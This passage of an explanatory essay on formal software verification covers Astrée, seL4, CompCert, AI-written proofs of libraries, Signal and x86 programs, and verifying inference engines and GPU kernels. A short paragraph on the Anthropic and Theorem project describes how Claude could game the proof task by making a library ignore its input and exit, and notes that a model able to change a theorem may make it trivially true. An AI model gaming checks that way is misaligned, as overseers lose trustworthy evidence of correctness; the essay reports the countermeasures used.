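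Many of the remaining alarms came from an interpolation function that divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the division was safe. But Astrée had analysed different positions in the table together, and its result allowed a difference of zero. The engineers added two instructions that turned on trace partitioning for this code. The next full run produced 11 alarms.

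At least two of the 11 pointed to real problems in the code. In one, the program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough, then read them again and divided by their sum, but the inputs could have changed since the check. Souyris and Delmas describe a milder case in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. The program stored the number 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit integer, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer expects, but the C standard doesn't require them to.

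Both papers conclude that an engineer who isn't an expert in static analysis can eliminate the false alarms. That conclusion is fair for the last 327 alarms, but the first 140 disappeared only after the developers had changed the tool. Souyris and Delmas add that users need to understand the principles of abstract interpretation, but they think software engineers can learn them.

### At the edge of the family

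Delmas and Souyris also tried Astrée on a program that converts messages from one format to another. The program had the same kind of main loop as the flight-control software but did little arithmetic and used much more structured data.

One false alarm involved a table with 52 rows. Each row gave a starting position in a second table and the number of entries to read from there. The largest starting position was 1,117 and the largest number of entries was 342, but no row contained both. Astrée combined them anyway and reported that the program might read position 1,458, although the meaningful data ended at 1,118. The engineers configured Astrée to analyse each row separately, which gave the right limit on the sum, but the alarm remained. Astrée's developers then had to improve how the interval and octagon domains shared information.

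From this experience Delmas and Souyris conclude that "a dedicated tool requires a one-to-one customer-supplier relationship." The customer has to reveal how its programs work and supply representative examples, and the supplier has to be ready to add or improve domains. They warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise to be useful. Kästner and colleagues, however, report that users rarely need to change their settings as a program evolves. Both can be right, because most revisions reuse the same coding patterns, but a revision that introduces a new pattern may need a new domain.

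Spacecraft software did require new domains. Between 2006 and 2008 the developers adapted Astrée to analyze software for the safety unit of the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo spacecraft. The program had only 14,000 lines, but it represented rotations with quaternions (groups of four numbers), which Astrée's existing domains couldn't handle precisely. With new domains, Astrée finished in under an hour with no false alarms. Bertrane and colleagues note that the analyzed program was a C version generated for the study, while the spacecraft's own software was in Ada.

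### AstréeA and concurrent programs

The programs in Astrée's original family carry out their steps in a fixed order. In a concurrent program, several threads (separate sequences of instructions) share the same memory, and the operating system can switch between them at almost any point. A sound analyser has to cover every order in which the threads' instructions might run.

AstréeA extends Astrée to a family of concurrent avionics programs. Miné's *AstréeA* describes programs that each have about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines of C. The threads' operations can run in far too many orders to examine one by one, so AstréeA analyses each thread separately. It records the values that the thread may write to shared variables and allows for them when it analyses the other threads. This may reveal further values that the other threads could write, so AstréeA repeats the process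 until no new values appear. On a program with 15 threads and 1.6 million lines, it needed at most six rounds and took about 30 hours.

The early results were much less precise than Astrée's. Miné recalls that the first prototype produced tens of thousands of alarms. Published alarm counts for the 1.6-million-line program fell from 12,000 in 2010 to 7,600 in 2011, and Bertrane and colleagues give about 1,100 in their 2015 survey. This is a large improvement, but the analysis still hasn't proved that the program has no run-time errors. Checking the 1,100 alarms at half an hour each would take one engineer around four months.

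Concurrency also made the proof depend on new assumptions. AstréeA assumes that all the threads run on a single processor and that a thread can run only when every thread of higher priority is waiting. The example below, simplified from one by Bertrane and colleagues, shows why these assumptions matter.

```
high-priority thread:        low-priority thread:
  if the lock is free:         take the lock
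    if x <= 10:                if x > 0:
      x = x + 1                  x = x - 1
  pause                        release the lock
```

The high-priority thread changes x without taking the lock. This is safe on a single processor, because the other thread can't run until the high-priority thread pauses. On two processors, both threads could change x at the same time. The avionics programs use this pattern, so an analyser that didn't assume a single processor would have reported errors that can't happen on the intended hardware. Users can turn the assumption off to analyse other systems, but the analysis is then less precise.

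AstréeA also relies on a model of the operating system of about 2,500 lines, based on the avionics standard ARINC 653. The result holds only if the real operating system follows the standard. The analyser assumes that programs create all their threads during start-up.

Bertrane and colleagues attribute many of the remaining alarms to lists, text strings and network messages rather than to concurrency. The old family of programs had not required Astrée's domains to describe these data structures. The new programs therefore differed in their data structures as well as their concurrency, and solving the problem of concurrency did not remove these alarms.

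### What the commercial version covers

Airbus needed support for Astrée over the lifetime of its aircraft, and the German company AbsInt has sold the tool since 2009. The current product checks C and C++ programs, including concurrent ones, for run-time errors, data races, deadlocks and misused locks. It has built-in support for ARINC 653 and for OSEK and AUTOSAR, two operating-system standards used in cars. It also checks programs against coding rules such as MISRA C, and AbsInt supplies test kits that help customers show regulators that the analyser works as documented.

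This is much broader than the original scope. In 2009 Cousot and colleagues listed concurrency, very complicated data structures and deeply nested loops among the features Astrée wasn't designed for. They warned that it was likely to be imprecise outside its intended family of programs, and being able to accept more programs doesn't remove that problem. A car manufacturer can use the tool to find errors in almost any embedded C program, but it may have to do a lot of tuning before the tool can prove that none remain.

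### Two other restrictions: seL4 and CompCert

The designers of the operating-system kernel seL4 could shape the program to suit the proof, whereas Astrée's designers had to accept Airbus's code as it was. seL4's designers left most decisions about memory allocation to programs outside the kernel, avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, and verified a single-processor version that handles interrupts only at chosen points. With these restrictions, they proved that the C code does only what a mathematical specification of the kernel allows, which is a much stronger property than the absence of run-time errors.

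Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that their proof of seL4 had taken about 20 person-years. About 11 of these went into the proof itself, and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Changing the kernel could also require a lot of work on the proof. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but it interacted with so much of the kernel that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

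CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of one property: if the source program has well-defined behaviour, the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), about three quarters of them proof. CompCert used fewer optimisations than mainstream compilers, and in Leroy's tests the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC at a common optimisation setting.

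These projects distribute the work of verification differently. The seL4 proof covers one program, and changes to that program require repairs to the proof. CompCert's proof also covers one program, but everyone who compiles with CompCert benefits because, as Bertrane and colleagues point out, nobody needs to verify each compilation separately once the compiler itself has a proof. Astrée needs a new analysis for each program, but the analysis is mostly automatic for programs in a supported family.

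The results can also support each other. CompCert's guarantee applies only if the source program has well-defined behaviour, and Astrée can prove that the program is free of many of the errors that would make its behaviour undefined. Astrée analyses C code and does not check for mistakes that a compiler might introduce. An engineer who uses both tools can extend what Astrée proves about the source code to the compiled program, provided both tools assume the same rules for C.

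### The conditions that made narrowing work

Anyone hoping to repeat Astrée's success on part of an AI system should look for the conditions that helped it in aviation. One was that Airbus's code was stable in structure. The programs changed often, but they came from the same code generator and kept using the same patterns, so a domain designed for one version usually worked on the next. In seL4, by contrast, even a small change can require a lot of new proof work if it affects the assumptions behind a proof.

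It also helped that everybody accepted the property. Engineers at Airbus agreed that a flight controller should not divide by zero, and the rules of C already defined most of the errors to look for. Cousot and colleagues consider this implicit specification essential to Astrée's success, because a written one can be as long and as hard to maintain as the program. CompCert had a similar advantage, since people broadly agree on what a compiler should preserve. The seL4 team had to write its own specification, and users have to decide whether it describes the kernel they want.

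The developers also worked closely with Airbus, which gave them real programs and explained the false alarms. When tuning wasn't enough, the developers changed the analyser. A company that received only the finished tool would have been stuck with the SYNC alarms. Such close collaboration is easier to justify when one customer has a lot of similar code.

Finally, failure was extremely expensive. Kästner and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its first flight in 1996 after a run-time error. It therefore made sense for Airbus to pay engineers to investigate every alarm. The cost of failure also explains why such a convenient code family existed. Avionics programmers had given up recursion and dynamic memory allocation to make their software more predictable before anyone designed Astrée to take advantage of these restrictions.

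## How proofs written by AI change the cost of verification

Astrée's designers had to work out the ellipse for digital filters by hand, and the seL4 team spent about 11 person-years on its proof. In both cases, finding the facts that the proof depended on took the most work. Language models can now find many such facts. People may therefore no longer need to build tools for narrow families of programs, because a model can write a separate proof for each program.

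### How a model and a proof checker work together

The loop that served earlier to explain intervals also shows how a model builds a proof.

```
x = 1
while x < 100:
    x = x + 2
```

Suppose a model has to prove that x is 101 when the loop ends. It might start with the invariant x ≤ 101. This holds at the beginning, and every pass preserves it, because the loop body runs only when x is at most 99. So x must be 100 or 101 at the end. If the model now writes that x is 101, the checker rejects the step and returns the part it couldn't confirm:

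x ≥ 100, x ≤ 101 ⊢ x = 101

The symbol ⊢ separates the known facts from the statement still to prove. The message shows that the proof has to rule out x = 100, so the model adds the condition that x is odd to the invariant. The starting value is odd and adding 2 keeps it odd, so the checker accepts the proof.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the same cycle in AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. A language model writes steps in Lean, Lean's compiler checks them, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. The most elaborate version of the system solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The simplest version, which does little more than repeat this cycle, also solved all nine, but it cost more on the harder ones.

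A wrong proof wastes computing time, but it doesn't lead anyone to believe something false, because a small, separate program called a checker rejects every invalid proof. If a model claimed that x is always even in a program where x starts at 1, the checker would reject the proof at the first step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason, since their fabrications matter much less when every proof is checked. However, the checker protects only the proof, so a model that can also change the theorem or the program may make the theorem trivially true.

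Having AI write proofs doesn't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem, because the method doesn't guarantee a final result, which is one of the five desirable features Rushby lists. If an agent has worked for a week without finding a proof, the statement may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the agent to prove, and no one can tell which from the failure alone.

A model can now look for the invariant instead of a person. Astrée's designers needed patterns that would work across a whole family of programs, because an invariant worked out by hand for one program was little use for the next. Such patterns are unnecessary if a model can find a new invariant for each program.

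### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on a large scale with Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes.

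Fuzzing a library requires a *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. The project's main idea was to treat each harness as a specification. A fuzzer runs the harness on many inputs to look for crashes, and the corresponding theorem is that no input below a certain size can crash it. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was applied to 239 entry points, each a fuzz harness.

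The researchers first compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The program is statically linked, so all the code it needs is in one file. The compiler also inserts checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined. Otherwise, the program could corrupt its own memory and keep running. Because the checks turn these errors into crashes, proving that the program never crashes also proves that it never makes them.

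A tool then combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of a single-threaded Linux process, and automatically generates the theorem. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, and every memory layout and operating-system response in the model, the program finishes normally, with no memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

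Sometimes the theorem is false because the library has a bug. Claude then changes the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the new program, and Claude tries to prove that instead. Claude could abuse this by making the program ignore its input and exit immediately, since such a program never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalised changes to the library, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged and audited every change.

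Lim and colleagues report that the project found hundreds of bugs. Some of them appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These discoveries help even people who never run the verified programs, because a fix to the source code works on any processor.

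OpenNET reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give a total of 180 million lines for the whole project, about a thousand times the length of the seL4 proof. A researcher's blog post, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), puts the total at a billion, but the lower figure fits better with 239 proofs of roughly 600,000 lines each. Nobody has to read these proofs, but people do have to trust the harness, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker and the computer it runs on.

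Most of the theorems concern crashes, but the method can also prove other properties that a harness tests. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that compression loses no data, at least for the calls the harness makes. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

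### What a fuzz test leaves out

A proof about a harness covers only what the harness does with the library. Lim and colleagues, whose group has worked on fuzzing for a decade, think this is a serious weakness, and they built a small library to demonstrate it. A client opens a stream of bytes, reads from it in pieces, and closes it. The read function works roughly like this, where `pos` is the current position in the stream.

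```
read(stream, len):
    if pos >= size: return nothing
    if len > size: len = size
    copy len bytes, starting at pos
    pos = pos + len
```

The third line has a bug. It limits `len` to the size of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left, which is `size - pos`. The harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes the stream. At that read `pos` is 0, so the two limits are the same, the theorem is true and the proof succeeds. The function is meant to support reading in pieces, but a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will copy 16 bytes from beyond the end.

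Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries for which Anthropic and Theorem had released proofs. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure was 6.5% for cJSON, a library that reads and writes the JSON data format, and 58% for zlib.

These percentages probably make the proofs look weaker than they are. A single call to a parser can run a large part of a library's code, and people who write fuzz tests tend to choose the functions that handle untrusted data. But a harness can call every function and still test only one order of calls. Two of the 29 harnesses had full coverage, but the measure doesn't show whether they would have caught a bug like the one above.

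Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats the input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skips any instruction that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof that this harness never crashes covers every sequence of calls it can produce. An AI agent wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries from their code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed them. Average coverage rose to 89.3%. Ordinary fuzzing with the new harnesses also found new bugs.

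They haven't proved the harnesses correct, and have published them as challenges for others. The proofs will be harder because the library's state now persists from one call to the next, so the prover needs an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls. In the example, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `size`, which the faulty line violates. In a real library, the invariant may have to describe, at the level of machine instructions, complicated structures in memory and which part of the program is responsible for each.

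Lim and colleagues say that a proof about such a harness would cover every well-behaved client, but their example does not cover them all. It encodes the size of a stream in one byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes, and it closes any open stream before opening another. A proof about it would not rule out bugs that need a longer stream or two streams open at once. They also left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Each offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for that many would be too large for people to review properly.

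### Signal and the proof of a security property

A messaging program could send every private message to a stranger without crashing. To prove that it doesn't, someone must first define what security means for that program. In November 2026, Google DeepMind took on such a problem with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs about software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions.

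The proof covers only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents proved selected security guarantees for a test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The program uses part of libsignal, Signal's library, and the proof doesn't cover the rest of the library. Security proofs for cryptographic protocols also generally assume that an attacker can't solve certain mathematical problems, which checking the code can't establish.

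Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proof is over three million lines of Lean. Press reports from the same week put it at more than six million, but even DeepMind's lower figure is about 18 times the length of the seL4 proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If that means 1% of the Lean text, they had to review at least 30,000 lines, more than three times the length of seL4's C code.

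DeepMind also tested whether its specification would rule out code with real bugs. According to Schock, the researchers took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. It also shows that the specification isn't so weak that any program would satisfy it. However, two known bugs are a small sample, and a specification can rule out both and still omit something important.

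### Zellic and ordinary computers

Most people run open-source libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and few on RISC-V. They typically use glibc, the standard Linux C library, which is loaded separately when the program starts. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began verifying x86 programs in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked Lean proof about a run of a program built with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

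The x86 version of a simple task can be far more complicated than the RISC-V version. Leip compares two implementations of `strcmp`, a function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. In musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, the function compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A program that uses glibc runs this code, and much more, before it reaches the first line its programmer wrote.

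Zellic narrowed the conditions to make the proof manageable. The proof assumes one specific processor model, no interference from outside the program, and that certain memory requests to the Linux kernel never fail. Under these assumptions, Zellic proved that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, including what it can print. Like the RISC-V programs, the program has a single thread and is statically linked.

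### What people still have to do

Paraskevopoulou used Claude to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. With human guidance, Claude wrote the entire proof, about 6,000 lines of Rocq, in 94.5 hours. Human experts had earlier spent several months on a 4,200-line proof for a closely related stage. This comparison somewhat favors Claude, because Paraskevopoulou gave it the older proof as a template, while the experts had to invent the method. But much of the work in verification is adapting a known method to a slightly different program, and that kind of work made changes to seL4 so laborious.

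*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) studies part of a decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions on one function, AI agents wrote the proofs and carried changes through them, while people controlled the specifications and had to approve each revision. The agents proved that the function is memory-safe and that, if it finishes, it agrees with a mathematical model of what it should do. The proof depends on stated conditions on the function's inputs and on assumptions about other functions it calls.

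Kleppmann expected this fall in cost to change what people choose to verify. A company such as Airbus can buy computing time much more easily than it can find people who know Rocq. Kleppmann also argued that AI increases the need for verification, since models produce more code than people can review. He would rather have a proof that the code is correct than read it.

The computing time still costs money. Lim and colleagues say the Anthropic and Theorem method needs to reduce the cost of generating proofs and find a way to reuse them when several libraries depend on the same code. Each theorem also applies only to one exact compiled program, so the proof needs repair whenever a new version of the library or compiler changes the machine instructions.

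Astrée's approach still has an advantage for the family of programs it was designed to analyse. Once the abstract domains exist, an ordinary PC can usually analyse a new version of a program without a person or a model having to discover anything new. Designing a specialised analyser can therefore still make sense for an organisation that often changes a large body of similar code.

### Whether cheap proofs make narrowing unnecessary

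Each of the 2026 projects narrowed its task, but they did so differently from Astrée.

| Project | Programs | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée | C control programs with a shared structure | No run-time errors | Input ranges, maximum running time, machine details |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Libraries of many kinds, compiled as single-threaded static RISC-V programs | Normal exit, plus anything the harness checks | Inputs under 64 MB, only the calls in the harness |
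| AlphaProof Code | One test program that uses Signal's library | Selected security guarantees | Sessions and messages between two people |
| Zellic | A single-threaded static x86 program | Runs that reach the main function end as specified | One processor model, several assumptions about Linux |

The restriction on programs has loosened a great deal. The 123 libraries include parsers, compression tools and networking code, and have little in common beyond a fuzz harness. Many use the dynamic memory and complex data structures that the original Astrée excluded. Astrée's developers needed about a year to extend it to a second family of avionics software, while Anthropic and Theorem didn't have to design an abstract domain for any of these libraries.

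Some of the restrictions on conditions also depend on how much work goes into the proof. Lim and colleagues explain that anyone can raise the 64 MB limit by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof. Zellic needed about six weeks to build a model of x86 programs and prove a first result with it. As AI models improve, researchers will probably be able to cover more processors and operating systems.

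Conditions on how other software uses a library are harder to remove, because someone has to decide which uses are legitimate. Someone also has to decide which properties to prove. Anthropic and Theorem avoided that decision much as Astrée did, by proving the absence of errors nearly everyone wants to prevent, and by reusing tests developers had already written. DeepMind couldn't do this for Signal's security guarantees, so people had to choose them.

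Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification services, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. In one example they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. After a couple of short prompts, the model had produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, some caused by the timing of concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but object that the exercise didn't establish that the code is correct, because the model wrote the description of the code as well as the proofs.

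A model can also help write the specification, as the harnesses by Lim and colleagues show. This saves a lot of work, but no checker can verify that the specification describes what people want, so somebody still has to read it. That is feasible for a library with a few dozen functions, but Lim and colleagues decided that it wasn't for OpenSSL.

The RISC-V and x86 work is also still limited to modeling processes with one thread. The software that runs a large language model handles many requests at once and spreads the arithmetic over thousands of threads on graphics processors, so these machine models would have to be extended considerably before anyone could use them to verify it.

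## Verifying the software and hardware that run a model

An AI service has to read images, documents and other files from strangers, and the libraries that Claude verified for Anthropic and Theorem include parsers for this kind of work. Much of the other software that runs a model is harder to verify because it uses thousands of threads at once and does approximate arithmetic. The table gives a property worth proving for each part and a restriction that makes the proof easier.

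| Part | Property to prove | Restriction that helps |
|---|---|---|
| File parsers | No file can crash the parser or corrupt its memory | Files below a fixed size, a single thread |
| Inference engine | Each request gets the result that the model's mathematics defines | One model design, exact arithmetic |
| Model compiler | The optimised program computes the same function as the original | Checking each compiled program instead of the whole compiler |
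| GPU kernels | A fast kernel gives the same output as a simple one | Steps and memory accesses that don't depend on the data |
| Isolation between users | One user's requests can't affect another user's answers | No shared caches, a small operating system |
| Protection of the weights | The weights can't leave the facility | Fixed software, few connections, one-way links |

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving examined this infrastructure in a RAND study. According to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page named after the study, they asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs.

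For *AI Security Priorities*, researchers from RAND and other organisations interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and then held a workshop. The experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. They put tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth and confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip uses it, fourth. More than 20 people contributed, so small differences in rank mean little. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification.

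### The inference engine

Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL recently began a project called Keystone, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They want to build an inference engine with a machine-checked proof that it computes the function defined by a transformer, the network design behind most language models.

An inference engine is hard to verify because of the shortcuts that make it fast. With *paged attention*, the engine stores each conversation's intermediate results in small blocks scattered around memory. *Prefix caching* reuses those results when two requests begin with the same text. *Continuous batching* lets new requests join a group that is already running.

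Prefix caching illustrates what the proof would involve. Suppose an engine stores its results in blocks of 16 tokens. The numbers in a block depend on those 16 tokens and everything before them. Two contracts might contain the same clause after different definitions. If the engine looked up blocks by their 16 tokens alone, it could answer a question about the second contract using the definitions in the first.

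Every stored block must therefore contain the numbers the model would compute from the complete text up to the end of that block. Each operation that adds, reuses or deletes a block has to preserve this invariant. The proof would assume that the GPU kernels do their arithmetic correctly.

### When a fast kernel equals a simple one

Engineers usually have a simple kernel they trust and a faster one they want to use. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) defines the two as equivalent if they produce identical outputs on all valid inputs. The paper's tool, Volta, is sound, and it is also complete for a defined class of kernels, meaning it can prove every true equivalence within that class.

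Volta achieves this by accepting only kernels whose sequence of steps and pattern of memory accesses are fixed in advance (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026, *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*). Many kernels for matrix multiplication and attention qualify because they perform the same operations whatever numbers they receive.

Attention is the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each earlier token i, the model computes a score sᵢ and a list of numbers vᵢ, and then combines them:

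output = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ)

A simple kernel computes and stores all the scores first. FlashAttention, a widely used family of faster kernels, works through the tokens in pieces and keeps only running totals. These are the largest score so far, m, and two sums:

ℓ = Σ exp(sᵢ − m)

o = Σ exp(sᵢ − m) vᵢ

Subtracting m prevents an overflow, since exp(s) is too large for a 32-bit number once s exceeds about 88.7. When a new token arrives with score s and numbers v, the kernel sets m′ to the larger of m and s and updates the sums:

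ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) ℓ + exp(s − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) o + exp(s − m′) v

Multiplying by exp(m − m′) turns every exp(sᵢ − m) in the old sums into exp(sᵢ − m′). The new sums therefore have the same form as the old ones, with one more token and the new maximum, and this form is the loop invariant. After the last token, the kernel divides o by ℓ. The factor exp(−m) appears in both and cancels, which leaves the original formula.

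### Why the order of addition matters

That proof is about real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. Just above 16,777,216, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. If we add 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back down to 16,777,216, and the same happens if we add another 1. But if we add the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218.

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order can depend on the chip, the software library and which thread finishes first. Because the order affects the result, the same network on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs from one run to the next. A fast kernel and a simple one will therefore rarely agree to the last digit, even if both are correct.

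Testers usually deal with this by accepting small differences, but a bug can also cause a small difference. Suppose a kernel is supposed to add 4,096 numbers of similar size but leaves out the last one. The total changes by about 0.02%, so a test with a 1% tolerance would miss the bug.

Koska and colleagues treat every floating-point number as an exact real number. This catches the missing term, because the two sums are different functions, but not errors caused by the number format. For example, a version of FlashAttention that never subtracted m would compute the right function of real numbers but would fail in practice once a score exceeded 88.7.

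The alternative is to calculate how large the rounding error can get. Yao and colleagues did this for TAO, a system for checking that an outside company ran the model a customer paid for. The check has to accept ordinary rounding differences and reject tampering. For each operator (a basic step such as a matrix multiplication), they calculated the largest error that the floating-point standard permits. They also ran four models on four types of GPU and measured the differences. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated worst-case errors.

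A proven bound on rounding error can be much larger than the error that usually occurs. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, each of which may round the result. A bound that holds for every order of addition has to allow for all the roundings going the same way, so it grows in proportion to n. In practice, results round up about as often as down, so the total error typically grows like √n. For a sum of 10,000 numbers, this difference alone makes the bound roughly 100 times larger than the typical error.

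The theoretical bound is sound but imprecise, like the intervals that Astrée's designers had to replace with ellipses. This imprecision can let cheating go undetected. When Yao and colleagues relied on the theoretical bounds alone, up to 2.4% of their attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded when they used thresholds based on the measurements. However, those thresholds aren't proven, and a new chip running the model honestly could produce a larger difference than any measured so far.

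Worst-case bounds get even looser as errors pass through many layers, so TAO applies them to only one operator at a time. If someone disputes a result, the two sides divide the computation into parts, find the first part where their numbers differ too much, and divide that part again. With ten parts per round, three rounds are enough to find one operator among 1,000. The theoretical bound may settle the dispute. If it is too loose, a committee reruns the operator and votes, which relies on most members being honest.

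Engineers can also remove the variation by writing *reproducible operators*, which always add numbers in the same order. Two correct runs then agree exactly, so no one has to choose a tolerance. Yao and colleagues object that this means abandoning the chip makers' mature libraries, redesigning parallel sums by hand and restricting how the hardware schedules its work. A facility whose auditors rerun some of its work might accept the loss of speed, even if a commercial chat service would not.

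Cryptography offers another way to check which model ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Yao and colleagues had judged earlier methods of this type orders of magnitude too slow for realistic models. Such proofs would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but they wouldn't show that the answers are good.

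### A mathematical model of PTX

Most kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs pass through PTX, an instruction language that the compiler ptxas translates into machine code for a particular chip. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* lists stability across several generations of GPU among the goals of PTX, which makes PTX an attractive level for proofs.

Memory is the hard part to model. When one GPU thread writes a value, another may keep reading the old value until the two synchronise. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) was the first formal analysis of NVIDIA's official rules for which values a thread may read. Koska and colleagues build on that analysis and illustrate the rules with a memory location x that starts at 0.

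```
thread 0:       write 1 to x
both threads:   wait at the barrier
thread 1:       read x
```

Thread 0 writes before it reaches the barrier, and thread 1 reads only after both threads have reached it. When a chain of events like this connects a write to a later read, the rules forbid the read from returning an older value, so thread 1 must read 1. Without the barrier, thread 1 could read either 0 or 1.

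To reason about a whole kernel, Koska and colleagues first let every read return any value. Fixing a list of these values determines each thread's behaviour, so they can analyse each thread separately. They then discard every combination of thread histories that breaks the memory rules. The kernel is correct if every remaining combination that runs to the end produces the specified output. If a mistake in the model ruled out every combination, this condition would hold even for an incorrect kernel, so they also prove that at least one remains.

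In one of their examples, two threads share out work by taking tickets from a counter that starts at 0.

```
ticket = counter, and add 1 to counter in the same step
if ticket == 0: x = 1
if ticket == 1: y = 2
```

Nobody can predict which thread will get ticket 0, but the memory rules guarantee that one thread gets 0 and the other gets 1. The kernel therefore always ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2. The proof depends on values that other threads have written, and GPUVerify tended to raise false alarms in such cases.

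AI models helped to write the Lean proofs, whose lengths vary a great deal.

| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket counter | 15 | 876 |
| Scaling and shifting a list of numbers | 18 | 1,077 |
| Simple matrix multiplication | 42 | 1,923 |
| Simple version of FlashAttention | 67 | 2,045 |
| Matrix multiplication for Ampere chips | 94 | 5,418 |
| Three kernels that route tokens between two small networks | 120 | 5,722 |
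| Matrix multiplication for Hopper chips | 98 | 16,973 |

The simple kernel and the Hopper kernel both multiply matrices, but the Hopper kernel's proof is almost nine times as long. Hopper chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, copy data and multiply matrices in the background, and the proof has to show that each copy has finished before anything uses the data. As with AstréeA, concurrency accounts for much of the difficulty. The average is about 75 lines of proof per instruction, compared with about 33 in the large RISC-V proof from Anthropic and Theorem.

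Koska and colleagues wrote these kernels by hand to keep them simple and expect compiler output to be harder to verify. They also don't prove that a kernel finishes. They argue that operators can detect a frozen kernel and restart it, while a wrong result can spread unnoticed through an entire training run.

Their proofs also assume that the kernel never does anything that PTX leaves undefined, such as reading from a misaligned address. This is hard to prove because ptxas may reorder instructions. In the following example, x and y both start at 0.

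```
thread 0:                         thread 1:
  if x == 1: undefined operation    x = y
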